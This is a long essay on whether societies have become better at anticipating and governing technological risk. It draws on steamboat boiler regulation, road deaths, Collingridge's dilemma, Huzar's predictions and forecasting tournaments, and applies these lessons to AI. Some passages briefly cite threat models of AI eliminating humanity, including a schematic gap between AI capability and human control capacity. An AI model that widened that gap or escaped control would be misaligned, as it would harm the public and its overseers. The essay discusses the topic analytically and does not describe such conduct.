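# Have societies become better at foreseeing and governing technological risk?

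## What it would mean for risk governance to improve

Technological risk governance is how societies control the dangers of new technology, through laws, treaties, funding rules, professional norms, liability and company practice. Governments have been doing it since the early nineteenth century, when steam boilers began to explode often, and have since had to deal with cars, synthetic chemicals, nuclear reactors and engineered organisms. Whether societies have become better at it matters now because of artificial intelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, and one that waits for proof may leave the public exposed. If two centuries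 of practice have taught societies to handle such problems, there is some reason to expect ordinary institutions to cope with AI, but if societies have mostly been slow and came through because earlier technologies did their damage gradually, there is a better case for stronger and earlier action.

### Anticipation and governance

The question involves two abilities, anticipation and governance. Anticipation means identifying a harm, and how it would come about, before it occurs on a large scale. Governance means controlling the risk. Either can succeed without the other. Scientists have known the basic mechanism of greenhouse warming for more than a century, but governments have been slow to limit it. Engineers could never foresee every way a nuclear reactor might fail, yet civilian nuclear power has killed far fewer people than coal. Both examples come from *Social Control of Technological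 Risks* (2016), by the environmental lawyer Edward Parson.

When a technology causes harm, it is not always obvious whether foresight or governance was lacking. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001), which draws conclusions from a set of histories of environmental and health hazards, helps by distinguishing two kinds of ignorance. Under "societal ignorance", nobody has the relevant knowledge. For example, the effects of the synthetic oestrogen DES on the children of women who took it came as a complete surprise. Under "institutional ignorance", somebody has the knowledge but the decision-makers do not. More research might reduce societal ignorance, but it would do little about institutional ignorance, which is a failure of governance even though it looks to the decision-makers like a failure of foresight.

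### Three meanings of "improved"

To say that societies have improved may mean that technology now does less total harm. It may mean that technology does less harm per unit of use. Or it may mean that societies have more capacity to control hazards, relative to the size of the hazards they are creating. A simple identity connects the first two:

total harm = harm rate × amount of use

The harm rate is harm per unit of use, such as deaths per 100 million miles driven. Total harm is this rate multiplied by use, so it falls only when the rate falls faster than use grows. The figures below, from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026), show how much this matters on American roads.

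| Year | Deaths | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths per 1,000 miles of road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 20,771 | 122 | 16.98 | 6.40 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 1,260 | 4.41 | 14.68 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 3,294 | 1.19 | 9.33 |

Between 1925 and 1972, the US traffic death rate per mile fell by almost three-quarters, but Americans drove ten times as far, so annual deaths rose by a factor of more than two and a half. After 1972 deaths fell, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* puts the 2025 total at 36,640.

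American road deaths per mile were already falling before 1972, by about 2.8 per cent a year, and fell by about 2.5 per cent a year afterwards. The larger change was in driving, which grew by about 5 per cent a year in the first period and by less than 2 per cent in the second. These averages hide some variation. The rate rose from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966, and without later safety measures the long decline might have stalled there. So on the first meaning American road safety got worse for half a century and then better, while on the second it improved at much the same pace throughout. The US Centers for Disease Control adopted the second meaning in *Motor-Vehicle Safety* (1999), which counts the falling rate as one of the century's public health achievements, although about twice as many Americans died on the roads in 1997 as in 1925.

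The rate also depends on the unit of use. Per mile of road, deaths were higher in 2024 than in 1925. Few people would measure use by road length, but for other technologies the right unit is less clear. Counting laboratory accidents per experiment, per laboratory or per scientist could give different trends. The two terms of the identity also don't move independently. Parson describes "rebound effects", in which people respond to an improvement by using the technology more. Drivers of more efficient cars drive further and undo up to a third of the fuel saving. A safety improvement could increase use in the same way, and total harm would then fall by less than the rate.

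Both of these meanings count harm that has already happened, so they are poor guides to a technology whose worst failure is rare and enormous. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer consented. On the three other submarines in the group, the agreement of those two officers would have been enough. B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. The philosopher Toby Ord tells the story in *The Precipice* (2020) to show how much depended on luck. The episode would not appear in a table of deaths. Parson makes a related point about reactors, that a few decades with few deaths do not prove that anyone has managed the risk well.

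Hence the third meaning. Ord holds that humanity's power has grown until it can destroy itself, while its wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all", and that risks to humanity's whole future leave no room for trial and error. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts a version of this for AI into symbols:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control for the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt what those systems do. The gap G widens whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control, even if control is improving. The formula is schematic because the two capacities have no common unit, so nobody can subtract one from the other. According to the paper, a widening gap also does not by itself establish that control is inadequate. The third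 meaning is the most relevant to catastrophic risk and also the hardest to measure.

Some of the disagreement about AI comes from people using different meanings of improvement. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), take encouragement from transport, where societies have developed safety standards over more than a century, having started with cars whose safety was not seen as the manufacturer's job. They concede that social media has gone less well, partly because its harms are much harder to attribute to a product. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, is concerned with capacity relative to the power of the technology. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that it is "deeply unclear" whether existing institutions have the maturity to wield the power that AI will bring. His worry is compatible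 with a long fall in harm rates.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In a 1980 book, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard explanation of why control tends to come late. He began from the premise that people can avoid a technology's unwanted effects only if they know that it has or will have them and are able to change the technology, but these two conditions tend to hold at different times.

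A young technology is easy to change, but its effects are hard to foresee because they depend on what people will build with it, how widely they will use it and how they will rearrange their lives around it. The effects become visible as use spreads. By then, other technologies depend on this one and would have to change with it, and firms and users have an interest in keeping it as it is. Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him in applying the argument to AI.

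Collingridge's own example was the car, as the philosopher Marvin Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 manufacturers and governments could easily have changed its design and use, but could not have predicted air pollution, leaded petrol or the reshaping of social life. Later they could see these effects but could change little. The example works for smog but much less well for crashes, which were already a visible hazard while the car was still easy to change. The Federal Highway Administration records 751 deaths in 1908, when fewer than 200,000 vehicles were registered. That is about 41 deaths per 100 million miles, more than thirty times the present rate. The dilemma seems to apply to particular harms of a technology rather than to the technology as a whole.

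The later half of Collingridge's dilemma may be harsher for AI than he supposed. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that the spread of hardware, continued progress in algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models could leave governments unable to restrain AI development. Collingridge described entrenched technology as expensive to change, but a government may have no way to recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

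Collingridge had little faith in prediction, so his response to the dilemma was to make decisions "corrigible", which meant choosing options whose mistakes can be found quickly and corrected easily. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list his other advice, including keeping several technical options open, managing entrenchment and making experts less dogmatic. They complain, with some justification, that later writers cite the dilemma constantly but engage little with the rest of his work.

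Croy objects that Collingridge's advice to keep technology corrigible relies on the foresight that Collingridge denied. Corrigibility costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend on it. A designer in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have estimated the cost of monitoring for it either. Croy's answer is that foresight is a matter of degree, because most technologies are only partly new. People in 1990 could forecast the consequences of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car.

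Parson builds on a similar observation. He replaces Collingridge's early and late stages with two sets of conditions that can vary separately from case to case. Knowledge conditions concern how well people understand, when they have to decide, what the harm is, which activities affect it, through what mechanism, and what an intervention would cost. Control conditions concern the ability to act on that understanding, which depends on technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. Knowledge can be good from the start if a new technology works through a familiar mechanism, as when a new factory process emits a well-studied pollutant. Nuclear power had poor knowledge conditions and strong control conditions, because the risk sat in a small number of plants with competent operators, engineers could add many layers of backup, and hardly anyone opposed strict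 safety itself. Climate change has had roughly the reverse. Parson then uses these conditions to sort well and badly managed risks. This scheme is best tested against the full set of cases.

The two conditions still interact, because weak political control can affect the estimate of the risk. Parson cites the work of Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how large a catch the stock can bear. Those who profit from fishing press for the optimistic end of the range of estimates, so overfishing persists despite laws against it.

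### How to record a case

Comparing cases across two centuries requires recording the same things about each. Four entries will do, three of them dates:

- the early warning, meaning the first credible published or official statement that a technology may cause a particular harm;
- the first binding rule;
- effective control, the point at which the harm actually comes down to a low or steadily falling level;
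- the harm done in between.

The European Environment Agency used a similar scheme when it asked its authors for the first credible warning, the main actions or inactions, the resulting costs and benefits, and the lessons. The agency found that the gap between warning and effective action was often decades long and sometimes exceeded a century. Its authors struggled most with costs and benefits, and the fourth entry here will often be the weakest too.

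The control lag is the number of years from the early warning to effective control. The years before and after the first binding rule are measured separately because a rule may achieve little. Congress regulated American steamboat boilers in 1838, for example, but its 1852 law was more effective. The lag excludes the years before the warning, which count against anticipation if nobody suspected the harm.

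Measuring a lag in years can also be misleading, because the harm depends on how much the technology is used during that time. If harm per unit of use stays constant, a technology whose use grows by 3 per cent a year will do about 27 times its starting annual harm over a twenty-year lag. One whose use doubles every year will do about 45 times its starting annual harm in only five years. A government could therefore cut its response time by three-quarters and still end up with more damage if the technologies it faces spread fast enough.

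Authorities can get a warning wrong in two ways. A false negative is a real hazard that someone warned of but the authorities did not act on in time. A false alarm, or regulatory false positive, is a suspected hazard that the authorities regulated but that later proved not to exist. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner (2013) count a case as a false alarm only if regulators imposed measures, so a media scare, a further study or a company's voluntary withdrawal does not qualify. Later evidence must also show with at least "high confidence", which they put at 67 to 95 per cent, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk.

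This standard makes false alarms harder to establish than false negatives. Scientists can identify a false negative when people fall ill, but to establish a false alarm they must show that something is harmless, often after regulation has ended the exposure they would need to study. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the same analysis labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real" without evidence of actual or potential harm. Where the science is unsettled, it is safer to count a case as neither a false alarm nor a false negative.

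The definition also excludes excessive responses to real hazards. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and proposed compulsory back doors, fearing that criminals would communicate beyond the reach of the law. Courts and the executive later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. Because criminals can use encryption, this case is not a false alarm in Hansen and Tickner's sense, though many people would call the restrictions a regulatory mistake.

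## Foresight: how well people have predicted technological harm

### When people became aware of the danger

Whether people have become better at anticipating technological harm depends partly on when they began to try, and many social theorists put that date within living memory. The best known of them, the German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1986), argued in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the opening chapter of his book *Risk Society*, that industrial societies had long fought over how to share out wealth. He thought that West Germans had begun to fight over how to share out risk as well by the early 1970s at the latest.

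Beck believed that the newer risks were different in kind. People could smell the filth in a medieval street or the early nineteenth-century Thames, but they cannot see or smell radiation or traces of pesticide in food, so they depend on experts to tell them about the danger. The harm crosses borders and can reach people not yet born. It also cannot be insured against, and Beck gave the example of nuclear plants, which private insurers would not cover. On this account, societies have had only about fifty years' practice in looking for the largest dangers they create, and one might expect them to be getting better at it.

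The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz found in the archives that most of what Beck considered new had already existed in France before 1860. *Beck Back in the 19th Century* (Fressoz, 2007) describes how Parisians quarrelled in the 1820s over a gasholder, a tank for lighting gas, ten times the size of the largest in London. Opponents imagined an explosion levelling the city, and pointed out that insurers would cover neither the tank nor their houses because nobody knew how large the risk was. Members of the Academy of Sciences, some with money in the technology, admitted that an explosion would be disastrous for the neighbourhood but thought it practically impossible. The government sided with them and imposed strict technical requirements.

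Similar disputes arose over other technologies. When smallpox vaccination reached France in 1800, the physician Marcus Herz wanted doctors to stop vaccinating and observe the people already vaccinated for the next eight or ten years. They could then vaccinate another 100,000 people, and vaccinate everyone only if it still looked safe after a generation. In the early 1820s the French government conducted a national inquiry into whether cutting down forests had changed the climate. In *The Lessons of Disasters*, Fressoz (2011) concludes that the people who carried out the industrial revolution were aware of the uncertainty and "knowingly chose to go ahead regardless".

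He calls this "disinhibition". In *Modernity and the Climate Crisis*, an extract from his book *Happy Apocalypse*, he explains that people first contemplated a danger and then normalised it. Safety standards and authorisation procedures generally legitimised technologies already in place. In a 2026 interview with Cambise, François-Mansuy and colleagues, *Beyond "Transitionism"*, he said that Beck had built on "a false history" that excuses earlier generations and is useful to polluters.

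Fressoz is right about the date. Beck himself conceded that industrial risks are as old as industry, so his remaining claims concern scale and insurability. The gasholder is a counterexample only to the claim about insurability, since an explosion in Paris would not have hurt anyone in Norway or anyone born a century later. But people can be aware that a technology might be dangerous without foreseeing the harm it will do, and many of the worried people in Fressoz's archives identified the wrong harm. Some French doctors, for example, wrongly feared that vaccination would cause the human race to degenerate. Fressoz proposes that historians assess which ways of organising expertise produced the better risk assessments, but his own cases mainly show that people worried.

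### Eugène Huzar's predictions

Eugène Huzar, a lawyer Fressoz studied, published enough predictions for someone to score them. His *La Fin du monde par la science* ("The End of the World by Science") appeared in 1855, and a longer sequel, *L'Arbre de la science* ("The Tree of Science"), followed two years later. According to a draft of Fressoz's article *Beck Back in the Nineteenth Century* (2007), Huzar got the idea as a medical student, when he saw an apparatus for solidifying carbon dioxide explode and kill the experimenter.

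Huzar did not oppose progress, which he thought unstoppable and expected to accelerate as science and industry fed each other. He argued that because scientists learn by experiment, they find out what an action does only after the event, and so cannot foresee all the consequences of what they make possible. He called this *science impresciente*, science without foresight. Engineers learn something from a railway crash that kills a trainload of passengers, but as human power grows, such accidents become more destructive, until one destroys the world. Toby Ord made much the same argument 165 years later, that risks to humanity's whole future leave no room for trial and error.

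Huzar's most striking prediction was that in one or two centuries, a world covered with railways, steamboats and factories would emit billions of tons of carbon dioxide. With the forests gone, he wrote, this "could well trouble a little the world's harmony". He was about right on both the date and the quantity. But the passage does not mention heat, and another translation, used by Fressoz, lumps carbon dioxide together with carbon monoxide. Four decades later the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, but he expected the warming to be slow and on the whole pleasant.

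Huzar also suggested that mining coal might shift the Earth's centre of gravity and tilt its axis, and that canals between oceans might disturb the currents and cause terrible floods. His main candidate for the cause of the apocalypse was a substance, not yet invented, that would set fire to water and burn the oceans. None of this has happened. He could have checked the first guess, because Henry Cavendish had measured the Earth's density in 1798. That measurement implies a mass of about 6 × 10²¹ tonnes, and a billion tonnes of coal is less than a trillionth of that.

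One hit in four may sound respectable. What matters, though, is how often a prophet warns about things that turn out to be harmless. Suppose a critic warns about a share *h* of harmful technologies and a share *f* of harmless ones. On hearing a warning from him, a listener should multiply the odds that the technology is harmful by

h / f

For a critic who warns about nearly everything, *h* and *f* are both close to 1, so a warning hardly changes the odds. Huzar came close to being such a critic. He wanted scientists to prove that canals, mines, deforestation and any other innovation were perfectly harmless before anyone went ahead. The carbon dioxide passage stands out today because readers know which of his fears to look for. Fressoz says that Huzar's books could be read as prophetic but in fact summarised the debates of their time.

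Huzar's demand for proof of safety also went much further than the modern precautionary principle, the rule that lack of full proof of harm is no reason to delay protective action. Applying his demand to vaccination would have led to something like Herz's halt and left many more children exposed to smallpox.

Huzar proposed a world council, the *édilité planétaire*, to administer his rule. Citizens would choose its members from the scientific elite. The council would license important experiments and give nations permission to clear forests, dig coal or cut through an isthmus, and a telegraph network would keep it informed of everything important. But the council would need the foresight that Huzar said nobody had, which is the same problem Croy found in Collingridge's advice. Huzar recognized this. He thought that a council guided by experimental science could only delay the catastrophe,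 and that humanity would need some new faculty of "prescience", which he planned to explain in a third book that he never published.

His readership, more than his predictions, is evidence against Beck. The first book appeared a month before the Universal Exhibition of 1855, where five million visitors came to admire machines. Fressoz reports that every major French periodical reviewed the book, mostly with praise, and that it had gone through three editions by 1865. It also inspired a series of sermons at Notre-Dame. Charles Dickens's magazine *Household Words* objected that laboratory accidents happened because experimenters knew too little, not too much. French readers in the 1850s had certainly met the idea that technology might end the world, but they had no reliable way to tell which technology might do so.

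### When foresight works

People predict a technology's harms best when it acts through a physical mechanism they already understand. They can then work out the harm before it happens, from how much of the technology there will be, how strongly it acts and who or what is exposed. Chemists did this in 1974 when they warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, and biologists can do it for mirror-image bacteria, which nobody has made. The Paris gasholder fits this pattern only partly, because everyone knew that lighting gas could explode but people disagreed about how likely an explosion was and whether anyone should accept the risk.

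Steam technology now seems just as simple, but it did not at the time. Many boilers exploded because of worn parts or because someone had screwed down the safety valve. Others exploded while temperature and pressure were falling, which baffled engineers. According to one theory, the water could float on a layer of overheated steam, touch the metal again as the metal cooled, and turn to steam all at once. Other theories involved electricity or the chemical decomposition of water.

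Railway accidents were also hard to explain. In 1842 a locomotive axle made of new, good-quality iron broke on the line between Paris and Versailles, causing France's first railway disaster. The Academy of Sciences considered rust, magnetism, a change in the iron's molecular structure and tiny cracks caused by vibration as possible causes. The last of these is close to what engineers now call metal fatigue. But the experts at the trial contradicted each other so badly that the court could not establish guilt.

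A mechanism that people understand in the laboratory may also behave differently at full size. In 1823 the chemist Humphry Davy warned a House of Commons inquiry into gas lighting that nobody could reason with perfect confidence from small experiments to a system 100,000 times larger. About a quarter of the gas in Paris leaked into the air in the 1840s, partly because engineers had not yet learned to regulate the pressure in miles of pipe.

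Statistics were a poor substitute for knowing the mechanism. In the mid-nineteenth century, Hector Carnot calculated that the remaining life expectancy of a twenty-year-old man in Paris had fallen from 37 years at the end of the eighteenth century to 26 in 1844. He blamed vaccination, which he thought had saved delicate children from smallpox only for them to die as young adults. Medical journals took the argument seriously. The change in mortality looked real, but vaccination was not the cause.

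Physics is little help in predicting harm that depends on how people respond. Fressoz points out that an industrialist who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor in the 1920s cut the carbon emitted per unit of power by a factor of ten, but global emissions rose anyway. An engineer could have calculated the saving per motor in advance, but forecasting total emissions would have required predicting what factory owners and their customers would do with cheap, convenient power over several decades.

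Foresight has improved unevenly. Knowledge of physical mechanisms has accumulated, so an engineer today can quickly rule out Huzar's tilting axis and explain most boiler explosions. People have made much less progress in predicting how whole societies will use a new machine.

### Organised foresight

In the United States, the Technology Assessment Act of 1972 created the Office of Technology Assessment to give Congress "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Technology assessment means studying a technology's likely effects in time for legislators to act on them. The Office began work in 1974. It could advise Congress but had no power to regulate.

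The Office closed in 1995, after Republicans won both houses of Congress. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written while the Office was under threat of closure, records that the Senate Republican Policy Committee wanted to save money and thought the Congressional Research Service could take over many of the Office's duties. Critics had raised much the same doubts before the Office existed. Some Republicans also considered it hostile to their interests.

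None of these complaints was about poor predictions, so the Office's closure is little evidence of whether technology assessment works. It shows how weak political support for foresight can be. When an assessment helps to prevent a harm, there are no victims to defend the budget, and a legislator who dislikes the findings has a reason to cut it.

Congress later rebuilt some of the Office of Technology Assessment's capacity elsewhere. Sargent (2020), in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, counts 16 technology assessments by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional audit agency, from 2002 to 2019, fewer than one a year. In 2019 the agency set up a science and technology unit and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. A review commissioned by Congress advised strengthening the existing bodies but, as the Congressional Research Service notes, did not evaluate reviving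 the Office.

Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, prompted a different approach. In the early 2000s some people feared that self-replicating machines would turn the planet into "grey goo", while others worried about ordinary toxicity. A 2003 law committed the US government to involving a wide range of people in the technology's development, and federal money supported a centre for the study of nanotechnology and society at Arizona State University. Scholars there promoted "anticipatory governance", in which researchers imagine several possible futures and largely give up on predicting a single one. They also consult the public early and bring social scientists into the laboratory, so that society is better prepared for whatever happens.

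Andrew Maynard, who helped lead this work, and a co-author argue in The Conversation that nanotechnology "got it right" and that AI developers, who consult a much narrower circle, should learn from it. They are judging their own field and have no comparison case. Nanotechnology has caused no disaster so far, but that could be because anticipatory governance worked or because the technology was never very dangerous. Nobody has come close to building a machine that could produce grey goo. Practitioners of anticipatory governance also make few definite predictions, so it is hard to say what would count as its failure.

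### Measured forecasting skill

Failed predictions are easy to see in a forecasting tournament, because the organisers ask for probabilities on questions with a definite answer and a date, then score the forecasts once the answers are known. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest tournament on extreme risks, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Some of the 172 questions would resolve within a few years, while others ran to 2100.

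The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes a project in which specialists and superforecasters went through four stages of forecasting and debate. Forecasts for 2100 cannot be scored yet, so the Institute also offered bonuses for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. The median specialist put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and of human extinction at 6 per cent, while the median superforecaster put them at 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds.

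By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the questions. The participants had badly underestimated AI progress. The table uses figures from the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
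| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These amount to fewer than four separate mistakes, because all the results depended on how fast the same kind of AI system would improve. The forecasters overestimated progress on two climate technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times the amount actually captured, and the specialists' was 60 times. In each of these cases the superforecasters expected less change than the specialists, which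 made their forecasts more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the trend rule. The Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. A no-change rule does very well on such questions until something unprecedented happens.

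AI systems now make forecasts too. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI entries were about level with superforecasters on its benchmark. Human professionals still beat the bots in the spring contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*. These contests measure skill on short-run questions, such as the average price of petrol next month.

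### Why scores reveal little about rare catastrophes

Forecasts of rare catastrophes are hard to score because there are almost no outcomes to compare them with. In the tournament, the median forecast of a catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent among specialists and 9 per cent among superforecasters. If the risk is the same every year, these forecasts imply a 97.2 and a 98.8 per cent chance, respectively, that the first ten years pass without a catastrophe. Ten such years would therefore favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.02 (98.8/97.2). Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would raise that factor to only about 1.14 (91/80). A catastrophe would favour the specialists by a factor of about 2.2 (20/9), but nobody could score the forecasts if it caused human extinction.

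So far, accuracy on short-run questions has not shown whose long-run forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run scores and their estimates of long-run risk. So neither the specialists' better forecasts of AI benchmarks nor the superforecasters' general record shows whether the specialists are right to fear AI more than the superforecasters do.

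The other hints are weak. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk, but this may only mean that they understood their colleagues. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people strongly worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence confirming their views when an embarrassing score was a more distant prospect. That could explain why four months of argument changed neither side's views, but it does not establish which side was wrong.

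The probabilities people state may also be unstable when they are very small. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the Institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages. An Institute employee, commenting on its announcement, expected specialists and superforecasters to be less affected by the wording, but had no measurement of how much less.

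## Learning from accidents: steamboats, aircraft and nuclear reactors

Unlike forecasters of rare catastrophes, the people who ran American steamboats had plenty of accidents to learn from. In most years between 1825 and 1860, several steamboat boilers exploded on the western rivers (the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries), usually at or near a dock. Steamboats became the first industry whose safety the US government regulated. Historians have since reconstructed both the explosions and the traffic, which makes steamboats an unusually good test of whether the regulation worked.

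### From the Helen McGregor to the Moselle

The first deadly explosion on an American steamboat came in June 1816, when the *Washington* blew up near Marietta, Ohio. The following year Philadelphia's city council asked a panel of experts for advice. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the panel could not say why boilers exploded, but recommended testing them much as gunmakers tested gun barrels, and fitting two safety valves, one of them locked to prevent tampering. The council sent the advice to the state legislature, which ignored it. Both measures became federal law 35 years later.

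In February 1830 a boiler burst on the *Helen McGregor* as it prepared to leave Memphis, killing perhaps sixty people. The House of Representatives told the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. He sent two men, but steamboat owners and officers refused to help them. Then Ingham read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, was studying the same problem but had no money for experiments. He offered to pay for them. The first list of experiments came to about $1,500, and historians generally regard the funding as the first federal grant for scientific research.

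The Institute's investigators worked from 1831 to 1836. They built a small glass boiler and a larger iron one, and disproved two popular theories. When they injected water into overheated steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further as they added more water. This disproved the theory that the water would turn to steam all at once and burst the boiler. They also found that water did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler. In a quarry outside the city, they raised the pressure slowly until boilers exploded, which disproved the western steamboat men's belief that only a sudden rise could cause an explosion. Other tests showed that heat weakened metal when there was no water against it.

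That last finding helps explain why so many boats blew up at the dock. The pump that fed the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat stopped. Crews kept the fires going anyway, because raising steam again took time. The water level dropped and the fire heated bare metal.

The Institute recommended inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties. Its report had little effect on the rivers. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) point out in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* that the Institute printed only 500 copies besides the version in its own journal, and that people were still arguing about the causes of explosions ten years later. Congress did nothing with the report until January 1838, when the Senate passed a bill that the House resisted. On 25 April the *Moselle*, a boat famous for its speed, exploded near Cincinnati with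 hundreds of people aboard. Estimates of the dead range from 81 to more than 180. The lower figure comes from an 1856 steamboat directory cited in White's *Blood and Steam* (2019). After the explosion, the House passed the bill.

### Why the 1838 law failed

The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. A federal judge appointed the inspectors, and the owner paid each of them five dollars per inspection. The inspector had to state whether in his opinion the boiler was "sound and fit for use", but the Act set no standard for deciding this and required no pressure test.

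An owner could therefore choose who inspected his boat. *Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008) draws on an 1848 survey of the law's failings by Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents. The judges who appointed inspectors often lived far from the ports and knew little about the applicants. Boats passed through many districts, so a captain could look for the most lenient inspector on his route, and inspectors who competed for the fee had a reason to be lenient. Even an honest inspector could learn little from the outside of a boiler.

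Congress otherwise relied on the courts. The law treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could prove there was none, and a crew member whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter. Juries thought this penalty too harsh for ordinary carelessness. Federal prosecutors brought eighteen cases in ten years and won nine, and six of the nine people convicted escaped all or part of their penalty. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages. Burke's informants said the presumption of negligence had driven respectable owners out of the business and left it to less responsible ones.

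Some of the technical rules were also poor. The Act required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, which let off steam but did not replace the water, and Burke heard that opening the valve by hand could sometimes set off an explosion. In 1832 a House committee had drafted a bill with a better remedy, which would have required engineers to keep the pump running at stops and a pressure test every three months. Nobody on the committee championed the bill, and Congress did not pass it.

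### The Act of 1852

In 1852 the US Congress replaced most of this system for passenger boats. The President now appointed nine supervising inspectors, who oversaw local boards with one inspector for hulls and another for boilers. All drew government salaries. Once a year the inspectors filled each boiler with water and pumped it up to one and a half times its permitted working pressure. They used water because it barely compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split without flying apart.

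Other provisions dealt with faults in the earlier law. If one board refused a certificate, no other board could inspect the boat until the owner had fixed the defect. Engineers and pilots needed a one-year licence, which the board could revoke. Every boat had to have a reliable supply of water to its boilers "whether such vessel is in motion or not". Inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach. Engineers had to report serious accidents or lose their licences. The boards could question witnesses under oath, and the supervising inspectors met every year to write rules.

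The boards used these powers quickly. In March 1853 the Cincinnati inspectors examined a collision in fog and suspended the pilots for failing to sound their bells and whistles every two minutes, as the new rules required. Mashaw reports that in the first year the rate of explosions fell by four-fifths and deaths fell by three-quarters. The supervising inspectors declined to say whether the law was responsible. Scientific American's *Steamboat Accidents* complained that many accidents had still happened since the law came into force.

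The new regulators also made mistakes. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the Evans safety guard, which had a metal plug that melted at a set temperature to warn the engineer of danger. By 1855 the Treasury had put it on hundreds of boats, although it apparently worked badly. The engineers who had to use it called it an "intolerable nuisance" and had got rid of it by the early 1860s.

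The control lag, counted from the Philadelphia panel's advice in 1817, was 21 years to the first binding federal rule and another 15 to effective control, if the drop in explosions in 1853 marks effective control. A few states legislated before Congress did, starting with Alabama in 1826, but their laws could not cover boats travelling between states. Ignorance explains some of the delay but not most of the last sixteen years, because the Franklin Institute had reported by 1836, and in 1840 a Senate committee recommended many of the technical measures that Congress adopted in 1852.

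### How much difference the laws made

Langlois and colleagues combined records of steamboat explosions on the western rivers with estimates of how far passengers and crews travelled, and found that travel had been getting safer since the 1820s. They thought that the account of an out-of-control industry regulated first by a weak law and then by a strong one ignored the amount of traffic. The figures below come from adding up their annual data for three five-year periods.

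| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Person-miles (millions) | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1833–37 | 45 | 437 | 1,987 | 0.220 |
| 1847–51 | 68 | 817 | 7,812 | 0.105 |
| 1856–60 | 25 | 402 | 13,706 | 0.029 |

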